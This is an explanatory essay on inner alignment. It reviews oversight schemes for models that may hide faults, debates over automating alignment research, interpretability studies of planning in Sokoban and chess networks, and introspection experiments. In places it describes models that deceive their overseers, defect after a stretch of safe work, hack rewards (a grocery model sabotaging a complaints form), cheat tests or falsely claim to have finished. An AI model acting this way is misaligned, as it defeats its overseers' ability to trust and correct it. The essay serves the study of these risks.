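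The same circularity appears when developers try to build a training process that catches misaligned models. Hubinger and colleagues observe that the process may have to be better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them. Making it that good may require training it with another optimizer, where the problem could recur. In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether iterated distillation and amplification was meant to solve this. In that proposal, a model answers hard questions with the help of copies of itself, and a new model learns to imitate the results. Hubinger called it a good candidate. He thought its main strengths were in outer alignment, but it also lets developers build a well-informed checker alongside the model by giving the checker access to the model's answers during training.

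His own proposal in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* also has a model help oversee itself. The overseer is an "amplified" version of the model, which in the simplest case is a person who can consult the model. The overseer has to ensure that the model always behaves acceptably, which is a weaker requirement than behaving well. For example, the model may make an honest mistake or do nothing of interest, but it may not deceive.

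Hubinger divides the difficulty into two problems. The recursion problem is how to keep the overseer acceptable when it is built from a model that may not be. If the grocery model has a hidden objective that ranks clean records above full shelves, its answers will reflect that objective when a person asks it to look for faults in itself. The oversight problem is how even an acceptable overseer can find what is wrong with an unacceptable model and make it acceptable.

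For the recursion problem, he suggests building the overseer from an earlier version of the model that the developers already trust. Suppose a model needs at least $k$ steps of training before it can deceive an overseer built from the version it started as. The developers then have the overseer check the model before $k$ steps have passed. If the overseer finds the latest version unacceptable, it tests the version halfway back to the trusted one, then keeps halving the range that contains the change. Among 1,024 versions, ten tests are enough to find a step at which unacceptable behaviour entered. The developers go back to just before that step and retrain in a way that avoids the behaviour.

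The scheme can therefore still work if a version of the model becomes unacceptable, provided the overseer catches that version before it learns to fool the overseer. The scheme also only has to handle models that training could reach, not every conceivable model. Hubinger thinks people will probably have to be part of the overseer, at least at the beginning, so that the overseer is more capable and better aligned than the model alone.

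This replaces the circular argument with a chain of checks, which works only if the first version is trustworthy and each step is short enough. The length of a safe step is hard to establish. Developers can't find $k$ by waiting to see when deception first succeeds, because a check that was deceived looks the same as one that correctly found no problem. A sudden gain in ability could also make $k$ much smaller.

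Even with a trustworthy overseer, oversight must meet four conditions. The overseer must be right whenever it judges the risk of unacceptable behaviour to be below some threshold. Whenever the risk is above the threshold, there must be some description of a situation that would convince the overseer of this. A search process must be able to find such a description without too much difficulty. There must also be a model, not too hard to find, that the overseer can confidently clear.

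Hubinger considers the last demand the most critical. The overseer is uncertain by default, so it withholds approval whenever a model could plausibly fail, and opacity doesn't help a model get approved. But to approve a model, the overseer has to understand it well enough to know that it would have seen a fault. Hubinger thinks the approach has little chance unless someone finds a way to make models this transparent.

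Developers could try to inspect the finished model, reward it during training for being transparent, or design it so that its goals and its knowledge of the world sit in separate parts. Separating them might be fairly easy for a small planner. The grocery model could write the planner's scoring rule itself, where anyone could read it, and train the network only to forecast sales. The grocery model is far harder to separate in this way, and developers have to trust it first.

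### Aligned only while its reasoning is limited

An earlier version may also be trustworthy for the wrong reason if it is suboptimality aligned, like the cleaning robot that does its job only because it believes the dirt it cleans up vanishes. Training selects such a model because its mistakes lead to good results, as evhub and colleagues point out.

Defects other than a false belief can also have this effect. In an example they consider perhaps more realistic, a model can achieve its objective through a simple strategy or a complicated one, and only the simple one suits the developers. The model behaves well until it has run for long enough to find the complicated one. Suppose the grocery model's objective is to receive as few complaints as possible. The simple strategy is to keep the shelves full. The complicated one is to redesign the complaints form so that customers give up halfway through.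 Until the model finds the complicated strategy, nobody can distinguish it from a model whose objective is to serve customers well.

Hubinger says that an overseer must therefore verify both that the model behaves acceptably now and that it would continue to do so in any situation it might meet in deployment, including ones in which it has more information or more time to think. Other AI systems might also look for situations that would make it defect.

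This is a problem for the plan to enlist the model, because the plan supplies what a suboptimality-aligned model lacks. To find faults in its planner, the grocery model has to study how an optimizer can score well without doing its job, and it may learn that it could do the same. An overseer built from a trusted earlier version has a related weakness, because amplification gives that version more help and more time to reason than it had when the developers came to trust it. The developers therefore also need evidence about how it behaves with those advantages.

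### Whether partial alignment is enough to start

Carlsmith argues that developers don't need a perfectly aligned model before they begin. His target is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an idea from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. This is an AI that can safely do every kind of intellectual work in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. An aligned superintelligence would qualify, and weaker systems probably would too. So if people could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also build an alignment MVP, and they may be able to build one even if they couldn't align a superintelligence by themselves.

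His other reason is speed. AI systems may soon do much of the work of making AI more capable, and if safety still depends on people, who are slow and few, they could run out of time. He also expects that an AI capable of escaping human control could do alignment research at this level, and would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. If so, the ability to do this research will probably exist before any disaster, and the question is whether developers can use it safely.

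Carlsmith sees a risk of circularity, because if developers needed a lot of AI help to build an alignment MVP, that help would have to come from something else. He is cautiously optimistic that they can avoid this because they would need mostly empirical research, which experiments can test, and less conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Developers could automate the empirical work first and use it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work. For example, they could withhold recent string theory results from a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. If so, the same methods might help people judge alignment research that they couldn't have produced.

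He also separates two ways of evaluating work, by looking at the work and by looking at where it came from. A manager's review of an employee's code may catch honest mistakes but not bugs the employee has deliberately hidden. If the manager has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding anything, the same review may be enough. On this view, a model can be useful before it is fully aligned, as long as it isn't scheming and ordinary checks can find its remaining faults.

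Carlsmith takes this further in a later essay in the same series, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AIs will have alien motives that lead to catastrophe. He accepts that a slightly wrong long-term goal may be disastrous if a superintelligence pursues it as hard as it can. But he wants AIs of intermediate ability that follow instructions safely and help make the next generation safe. Most importantly, these AIs must refuse to deceive people, resist shutdown or seize power. Their reasons for refusing can be strange, as long as they refuse whenever they have a real opportunity. He compares this with image classifiers, which are reliable enough for many uses even though odd inputs that wouldn't fool a person can fool them.

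He lists several limits to this reassurance. An AI with some long-term goals may look for the nearest harmful option that its principles don't rule out. It may only be pretending to have the principles. And the stranger its motives are, the harder it is to predict how they will apply to a case it has never met. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs smarter than people, and would want to move on from any such arrangement quickly. (He wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, and says that he speaks only for himself.)

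His proposal also weakens the argument this section began with. The grocery model was supposed to prevent drift because drift would harm something it cared about. A model that only follows instructions and has no long-term goals doesn't have that reason to care what its planner does next year. It would need an instruction to prevent drift, or principles that cover the behaviour of things it builds as well as its own. A rule against deceiving people, for example, doesn't obviously forbid training a planner that turns out to deceive them.

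### Whether an exploitable model could repair itself

A model may have good goals and still be easy to fool. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that such a model wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, especially if it could improve itself and remove the weakness. FAR.AI is much more concerned about "helper" systems that train or check others. When a helper's ratings serve as the reward, training pushes the other system to exploit any flaw in those ratings.

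The grocery model is in both positions. It is the main system when it deals with the shops, and an occasional error there may do little harm before the model corrects it. It is the helper when it deals with the planner, because it decides what counts as a good plan, so its own weaknesses can end up in the planner before it has repaired them, even though its goals are sound. Hubinger's overseer could have the same problem if it consists of many copies that answer parts of a question, since one bad answer can spread to the rest.

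Greater ability may not fix this problem. FAR.AI's researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. The program won 97% of its games, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers put the chance that anyone would solve the problem before AI transforms society at only 20%, the chance of a solution afterwards at 45%, and the chance of no solution at 35%. These were subjective estimates from 2023, but they show how much the hope of self-repair depends on an assumption that FAR.AI doubted.

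### Errors that nobody notices

Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith quotes, objects that people can't evaluate alignment research well enough even when other people produce it. For ten years, they couldn't decide whether he or Paul Christiano was right, although he believes both were honest. He doubts they would do better with research from alien minds that may be lying. Carlsmith replies that the AIs only have to match top human experts, which makes their work much easier to check than a superintelligence's. But he admits that the long disagreement raises the awkward question of who decides which experts are top.

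In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute raise an objection that applies even if the AI agents don't lie. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents works with people to estimate the chance that the next generation is scheming. They grant the plan's requirement that the initial agents aren't scheming, but argue that people could still end up deploying a misaligned AI that they believe to be safe.

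The danger lies in tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong and no clear test can correct it. Training on human approval then rewards research that looks right, so the errors that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Some may be mistakes that no person would think to look for, as when an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Current models already make many errors that are easier to catch. The paper cites company figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

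Results that are each sound can also lead to a false conclusion when combined. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a misaligned successor. If they are independent, the chance that all five miss it is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. Now suppose all five rely on the same assumption, and there is a 2% chance that it is false and every test misses the successor. The chance that all five miss it is then just over 2%, about 2,000 times higher. Bowkis and colleagues think people and agents could easily misjudge how results are connected, particularly when all the agents share the same weights and training data.

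This also limits how far copies of a model can check one another. In a discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, one participant suggested running a varied group of simulated researchers that would probably fail in slightly different ways and could repair one another's faults. The suggestion depends on that variety. He also imagined a simulated researcher that plans to work safely for six months and defect once someone asks it to create a successor. He thought developers might be able to detect such a plan. If they can't, six months of good work is no evidence that the researcher will safely carry out the most important task, creating a successor.

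Carlsmith and his critics disagree mainly about how much experiments can settle. He compares empirical alignment research with ordinary science, which has a good record of correcting its errors. Bowkis and colleagues reply that ordinary science could be wrong for decades without great harm, as physicists were about the ether they thought carried light, whereas one overconfident assessment could lead people to release a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake. They add that even routine experiments involve many judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and what a result implies about a more capable model. A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* suspected that AI capabilities might be easier to automate than alignment, however hard people try, because people can use revenue to tell whether a system is capable but have to rely on their own fallible judgement to tell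 whether it is aligned.

Carlsmith concedes that someone has to combine the experimental evidence into an overall judgement of risk and that this is partly conceptual work, but he expects that people can do most of it for an alignment MVP. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must first learn to do these hard-to-check tasks reliably, though they don't claim that the plan is bound to fail. Developers could train agents on checkable tasks and predict how well the skill will carry over to the hard-to-check ones, or they could break hard tasks into parts that people can judge. The first method requires a prediction that nobody can test directly, and existing versions of the second have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share flaws.

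## Experiments that look for search inside trained networks

Developers would depend less on tests and on a model's own reports if they could find the process inside the model that chooses its plans and see what that process aims at. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth proposes that developers go further and set the aim themselves once interpretability tools (methods for working out what a network's internal numbers represent) are good enough.

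### Setting the target of a search directly

Wentworth's "Just Retarget the Search" proposes that developers find the model's internal concept of whatever they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, and then find its internal search process. They would rewire that process or change its input so that it aims at the concept. This would remove the inner alignment problem, because developers would no longer rely on training to produce the right mesa-objective. They would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence. He also expects that they would have to repeat the operation during training, while the search is still forming, so that the model doesn't become capable with the wrong goal first.

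The proposal assumes that models and people arrive at similar concepts ("natural abstractions"), so that developers can express their target in the model's terms. It also assumes that the model contains a retargetable search, which takes its goal as an input and works for many different goals.

A critic in the comments expected the second assumption to be false in the systems that matter. A model that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but most of the work would then go into generating good candidates, and changing the target used to compare them wouldn't change how the model generates them.

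Shortcuts that suit only one goal cause a related difficulty. A*, a standard method for finding routes, ranks each partial route by

$$f = g + h,$$

where $g$ is the cost so far and $h$ is an estimate of the cost still to come. Suppose an agent at (5, 5) on an open grid used to head for (10, 5). Someone changes its target to (0, 5) but leaves the old estimate in place. A step left, towards the new target, scores 1 + 6 = 7, while a step right scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lower scores are better, so the search sets off in the wrong direction. It may get there eventually, but the estimate now slows it down.

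Wentworth replied that general methods can produce such estimates for any goal. In a maze, for example, one can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance between any two points. Another commenter pointed to Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with highly specialized rules for judging who is winning. If its goal were instead to collect as many pawns as possible, its search would still run, but those rules and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Finding equally good replacements would probably take a separate learning process. Someone conceded in reply that specialized systems are faster but argued that the most dangerous AIs will be general ones, which can't rely on shortcuts for a single goal.

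The two sides came closest to agreeing on a model that calls the same search repeatedly, once for its main task and then for each subproblem. Developers would need to retarget only the outermost call. The critic found this design plausible but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training.

Even there, a correctly aimed search can return a misaligned optimizer, because what it finds may itself be an optimizer. One commenter noted that people build specialized tools instead of doing everything in their heads, and that a general AI would probably do the same. An AI trying to serve human values could easily use gradient descent to build powerful systems that optimize something measurable, but it wouldn't know how to build one that optimizes human values. The commenter called this "a recursive form of the alignment problem". In the grocery example, retargeting could aim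 the model at keeping shelves full, but the planner it trains could still learn to minimize recorded shortages.

### Whether training favours search

Retargeting also has no use if networks don't learn to search. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) gives reasons for and against expecting transformers to learn it. Search is a compact way to store a complicated policy. In chess, for example, a short program that looks ahead could replace a long book of openings. But running that program takes more computation than looking up an answer. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can take. Its layers don't share weights, so it has to learn a subroutine again for each layer that uses it.

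For example, a transformer with 15 layers that needs two of them to evaluate a position can do at most seven evaluations in sequence. Because its layers don't share weights, it has to learn the evaluator separately for each one. Hubinger and colleagues expected training to favor search once the training is varied enough. Unshared weights make search harder to learn, so a transformer needs more variety before training favors it.

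The amount of computation a search needs matters less than it seems to, because ordinary training, unlike a search for the smallest circuit, doesn't usually reward a network for computing less. It rules out only searches too long for the network to run. Recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, can run longer searches. So can a language model that writes out its reasoning, because it runs all its layers again for each new word.

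Learned search might also be hard to recognize. NicholasKees and janus point out that people seldom list complete solutions and score them. A chess player may look for threats that any good plan must deal with, and a traveller knows before choosing a destination that a long trip will involve an airport. A researcher who looks only for candidate moves could miss this kind of search.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

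Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards, without an explicit model of how the game works. It solved more levels when it could process the opening board several times before moving. We would expect this of a planner, but complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

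Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of this design. They define a planning agent as one that forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activations. One probe predicted the direction in which a box would next leave a given square, if any box would. It received only the 32 activations that one layer stores for that square and chose among five possible answers, so it had 160 weights, too few to do much planning itself. It still did far better than a probe that received the raw board.

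The predicted pushes formed routes that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route proved impossible, the network replaced it with another. The researchers could also steer the agent by changing the activations that represented its plan.

The last step is essential, because a network may contain information that it doesn't use. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested for this in a 1.29-million-parameter network on difficult levels. They changed the activations until a probe gave a different answer, then checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

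| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1, out of 100) | Interventions that worked, on average | Interventions that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The F1 score counts both missed cases and false alarms. For box directions, the best-case figure counts a success if the researchers could induce any of the three alternative directions without an obvious dead end. The probes for the agent's direction and the next box predict fairly well, but interventions based on them rarely change what the agent does. The probe for box directions predicts at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead, and the network apparently uses the information this probe detects.

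In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in the strict sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. They couldn't find any representation of a plan's value. The levels on which the network needed more thinking time also weren't the ones on which A* had to examine more positions. The network might instead have been improving a single plan by rules of thumb.

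In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, an overlapping team (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced how the network's weights build the plan. They found that 59 of its 96 channels, each of which holds one activation for every square, store the future paths of boxes or the agent. When they erased what these channels carried over from the previous step, the solve rate dropped by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the difference isn't simply due to the number of channels. Changing the activations in the box and agent channels made the agent take a different action in 88.1% of cases.

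The weights between these channels extend a path one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which travel back along a path and erase it so another can replace it. When two paths compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. The researchers found the same main components in four more networks they had trained separately.

From this, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They argue that the path activations work somewhat like estimates of value, which the 2024 probes had not found. NicholasKees and janus had warned that when a probe finds nothing, the network may still be doing the computation in a format the probe can't detect. It is less clear whether the network meets the definition by Hubinger and colleagues, because the network compares fragments of paths rather than whole plans, and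 its objective isn't stored in one place.

In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, but the path activations don't encode how long a path is. The network usually picks the shorter path only because a shorter path connects a box to its target sooner. The researchers used this to make it pick the longer of two paths. This mismatch with the training reward is harmless here, but it supports Wentworth's critics. The tendency to pick short paths comes from how the search runs, so it would remain if developers found and replaced a "target" inside the network.

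### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, combines a neural network with an external program that searches through possible games. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network, a transformer with 109 million parameters and 15 layers, proposes a move after processing the board once. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network didn't, since these were the most likely to require looking ahead.

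Their main method was activation patching. They slightly altered a position so that the best move changed, then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the network while it processed the original. If this lowered the probability that the network gave to the right move in the original position, the original activations for that square must have contained information the network used to choose it. The researchers measured the drop in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the right move.

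The third move in a puzzle is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Patching its destination square in the tenth layer lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.88}} \approx 13\%.$$

Patching the network's activations at the most influential square in each chess puzzle, excluding the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by only 0.55 on average. In over 10% of puzzles, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 when the researchers set a single number to zero. This number, one of about 1.5 million of its kind, controls how much information flows from the destination of the third move to that of the first. A probe of the network could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of an untrained copy of the network.

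Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the network compares different lines of play, as a search would, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. He used 609 puzzles that had two roughly equally good continuations. Interfering with the third move of one continuation often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if it weighs the two against each other. Cruz also found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh. He could not rule out that the network recognizes sophisticated patterns instead of planning.

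A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer chose the solution, but the final output was a different move. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The usual signs of look-ahead were present, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, but the late layers replaced the solution, often a sacrifice, with a more cautious move.

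To test whether caution was the cause, the researchers changed the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 more but failed 129 that the original had solved. The training objective didn't cause the errors, because if these positions had come up in training, the target would have put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move. The caution probably helps in ordinary games, but the network also applies it in positions where it leads to mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues don't know exactly how the late layers produce it, and they did the causal tests on only one network.

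Wentworth's two assumptions don't cover this problem for retargeting. Even if developers found a real search and aimed it at the right target, later layers could override the result. Developers would have to examine the whole path from the search to the output.

### Learning procedures inside transformers

Researchers who study game-playing networks look for search over moves, while those who study in-context learning look for search over predictors, which is closer to a model creating an optimizer. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) presented evidence that trained transformers run gradient descent on examples in their input, and von Oswald and colleagues later presented similar evidence for sequences. However, the predictor that such a network adjusts may be only a matrix.

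*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reviews the results that followed. One is a proof that a transformer with $2L$ layers can simulate $L$ steps of gradient descent on a small neural network with two layers. In principle, then, the inner process can train another network and not just fit a matrix. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that any trained model has them. A transformer with 100 layers would also get only 50 steps, far fewer than it usually takes to train a network to plan.

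According to the review, there is overwhelming evidence that transformers can solve simple learning tasks in this way, but very little evidence on more complex tasks. The review called for better methods of distinguishing inner optimization from other kinds of in-context learning. Such methods are still needed because a network can improve as it sees more examples without containing an optimizer. For example, the two-layer transformer that Gibson and colleagues studied in 2026 learned from context without any inner search.

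### What is still unknown about language models and sub-optimizers

Language models are harder to study than game-playing networks. In chess and Sokoban, researchers knew what a future move looks like and on which square to look for it. A plan for an essay or a computer program has no such fixed place, and a linear probe needs someone to decide in advance what it should predict. (Tools that turn activations into text may help with this.)

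Explanations of language models are also less general. Taufeeque and colleagues note that one of the most extensive sets, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, relies on causal effects measured in particular prompts. Their own analysis of the Sokoban weights applies to every input. This matters for alignment because developers can't use an explanation that holds for one prompt to predict what the model will aim at in a situation they haven't tried.

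Taufeeque and colleagues call it unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, optimize a goal internally. The recent papers by Hanna and Ameisen and by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also leave this question open. There is more evidence that language models can override their own correct answers. Sandmann and colleagues cite two studies in which this happened in late layers. False examples in the prompt caused it in one study, and a tendency to agree with the user caused it in the other.

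None of these experiments found a sub-optimizer whose objective conflicts with that of the model containing it, but none were designed to look for one, so this is only weak evidence that there are none. The chess network comes closest, since one part of it finds a winning move and another part rejects it. But there is no evidence that the layers that reject the move search for anything, and both parts were produced by gradient descent rather than one by the other.

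To find a real case, researchers would have to identify two searches in the same model, work out what each optimizes, and show that one had produced the other. They would then need a situation where the two objectives lead to different choices. Even in the Sokoban network, where they know most of the mechanism, they had to infer one preference from the way paths grow.

If the model creates a separate network, such as the grocery planner, researchers can inspect the planner directly, but they learn little about it by inspecting its creator, so each new network needs its own inspection. Taufeeque and colleagues made some progress towards automating this work with a simple method for labelling channels, which worked on the four additional Sokoban networks. Those networks shared one design and one task, whereas a successor might differ from its creator in both.

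## Telling a model about the problem and checking what it reports

Inspecting every new network from the outside is slow, so developers would like help from the model that created it. The model has to learn what a misaligned sub-optimizer is, recognize when its own computation or something it has built fits that description, and then act. It also has to report which sub-processes exist, what they optimize for and what it did about them, in a form that people can check. Either the action or the report can fail without the other. The grocery model from the earlier example might repair its planner but give a useless account of the repair, or it might describe the fault perfectly and leave it unrepaired.

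### From reading about the problem to acting on it

A language model can easily learn about the problem of sub-optimizers from its training data or a prompt, and then explain it well. But it could give the same explanation whether or not a sub-optimizer had formed inside it, because a text about sub-optimizers contains no information about that particular model's activations. Similarly, a medical student can explain how kidneys work without knowing the state of their own.

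*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) sets out four conditions for a self-report to count as introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This dependence must run through the model's internal processing, because a model that infers its state from its own earlier output is using evidence available to any reader. Finally, the model must have represented the state internally as its own before putting it into words. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer may fail the second condition, since it may only be repeating a phrase learned in training.

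Introspection matters mainly for processes inside the network, because the model can inspect a program or a separate planner from the outside, as its developers can. The model must still recognize that the planner is an instance of the problem, which was one of the five conditions for enlisting a model.

Some evidence suggests that models can describe the preferences they have learned. Lindsey cites work by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for each option's attributes. The models could then report these weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved the reports. But the weights governed the choices of the whole model, not those of a sub-process. The researchers could also check the reports against weights they had set themselves, which isn't possible for an objective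 that arose by accident.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) is relevant to whether talking about a problem changes how a model acts. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles that applied to the case. They trained only the reflections, yet the model also behaved better on tasks that nobody interrupted. Most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the concepts this training had added to the model's activations.

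Developers might use the same method to get a model to check what it builds. But they would then be training the model's statements about its checks, which they hoped to use as evidence. If a model has learned to say that it always inspects its planners, that statement is weak evidence that it inspected a particular one.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues described a more general difficulty in training a model to give good reports, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. Latent knowledge is what a model has worked out internally but does not reveal. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that people can see only through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI may know about the theft because it predicts what happens in the vault, while the people watching the video see nothing wrong.

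Suppose developers train a reporter, an extra component that reads the AI's activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They reward it for answers that people believe are correct. It could learn to translate the information in those activations into answers, or to predict what a person would conclude from the video. Both methods give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so the training data can't distinguish them.

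Mistakes in the labels make this problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 examples and get 20 of them wrong. If the AI is right about all of them, a reporter that always states what the AI knows agrees with 980 labels, while one that perfectly predicts human beliefs agrees with all 1,000, so training favours the second. With perfect labels the two would tie, and the result would depend on which was easier to learn.

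The same thing can happen when the grocery model reports on its planner. Suppose reviewers believe the planner is sound unless they can see a fault.

| Actual situation | Reporter that states what the model knows | Reporter that predicts reviewers' beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The planner is sound | Sound | Sound |
| The planner is flawed, and both the model and the reviewers can tell | Flawed | Flawed |
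| The planner is flawed, and only the model can tell | Flawed | Sound |
| The planner is flawed and has misled the model, and the reviewers can't tell | Sound | Sound |

The third row is the ordinary problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The fourth is specific to sub-optimizers, and even a perfectly honest reporter doesn't help with it. For example, the planner might also supply the grocery model with sales forecasts that show no remaining demand for flour. The grocery model would then believe that removing flour from the catalogue serves customers well. It would report this sincerely, and might defend the planner with good arguments.

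Developers would also have to question the planner, because it has the knowledge they need. If the planner is a separate network, they can build a reporter for it. If it has formed inside the grocery model, the knowledge is somewhere in that model's activations, but perhaps not in the part that produces its reports. How well questioning works therefore depends largely on how much of its own processing a model can put into words.

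### Asking a model whether it notices a planted concept

Lindsey tested this by inserting known concepts into a model's activations. For each of 50 randomly chosen words, he recorded the activations just before the model replied to a request to talk about that word, subtracted the average for other words, and used the difference to represent the concept. He then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it noticed any. In some trials, he added one of the representations while the model answered. The model succeeded if it reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly.

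Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 did best among the models he tested. The results for Opus 4.1 depended heavily on the set-up.

| What the researcher did | How often Opus 4.1 appeared to notice |
|---|---|
| Explained the experiment and planted a concept, at the best layer and strength | About 20% |
| Explained the experiment and planted nothing | 0 of 100 trials |
| Explained the experiment and planted a random pattern, at high strength | 9 of 100 trials |
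| Planted a concept but asked only whether anything felt unusual | 2 of 50 trials |

To check whether planting a concept made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey planted the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the usual answer was no. The number of yes answers didn't rise. Even in successful trials, he could verify only that the model had noticed something and named it correctly. It may have made up other details, such as that the thought felt "overly intense".

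These rates make a positive report far more informative than a negative one. Suppose that a researcher plants a concept in half of all trials. If the model reports nothing, the probability that a concept is present falls only from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 44\%.$$

A positive report, by contrast, is strong evidence, because there were no false alarms in 100 trials, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Developers who ask a model whether it contains a misaligned sub-optimizer are mostly hoping to hear "no", which carries little information. The 20% figure also comes from the layer and strength that worked best, and nobody would adjust a real sub-optimizer to make it noticeable.

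Models probably can't reliably identify what they have noticed. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment extensively with large open models. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify it, and they tended to name common, concrete things instead. Introspection could therefore prompt developers to inspect a model, but they would still have to find out what the sub-optimizer aims at.

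Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the case of the misled model. He put a random word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident, but when he also planted the concept of bread in its activations from before the reply, it was more likely to claim that it had meant the word, and it invented a reason. Planting the concept after the reply did not have this effect. The model was consulting its earlier internal state, as it should, but Lindsey had tampered with that state. A sub-optimizer that can write to the same activations might be able to do the same.

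A model's knowledge of itself may also come from something other than introspection. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model could, which they took as evidence of privileged access. This held on simple tasks, but not on complex ones or on tasks unlike those in training. Lindsey reports that Song and colleagues later attributed the advantage to models being generally better at predicting models similar to themselves. If so, a model might predict a subagent with the same weights fairly well, but it would have no such advantage in predicting a planner it had trained from scratch.

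### What a model can put into words

In the experiments on verbalizable representations, the researchers tried to separate what a model can report from the rest of its processing. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, it measures how a small change to the activations there would change the activations in the last layer, at the same position in the text or later, and averages this over 1,000 texts:

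$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$ at position $t$. If we multiply the activations by $J_\ell$ and then by the matrix the model uses to turn its last layer into words, we get a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations make the model more likely to say, now or later.

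For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

They then split each concept's representation into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The expressible part held only about 6–7% of the variance but largely determined what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of an item from some category, such as a sport, and replaced one part of that item's representation with the same part of another item's. Replacing the expressible part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

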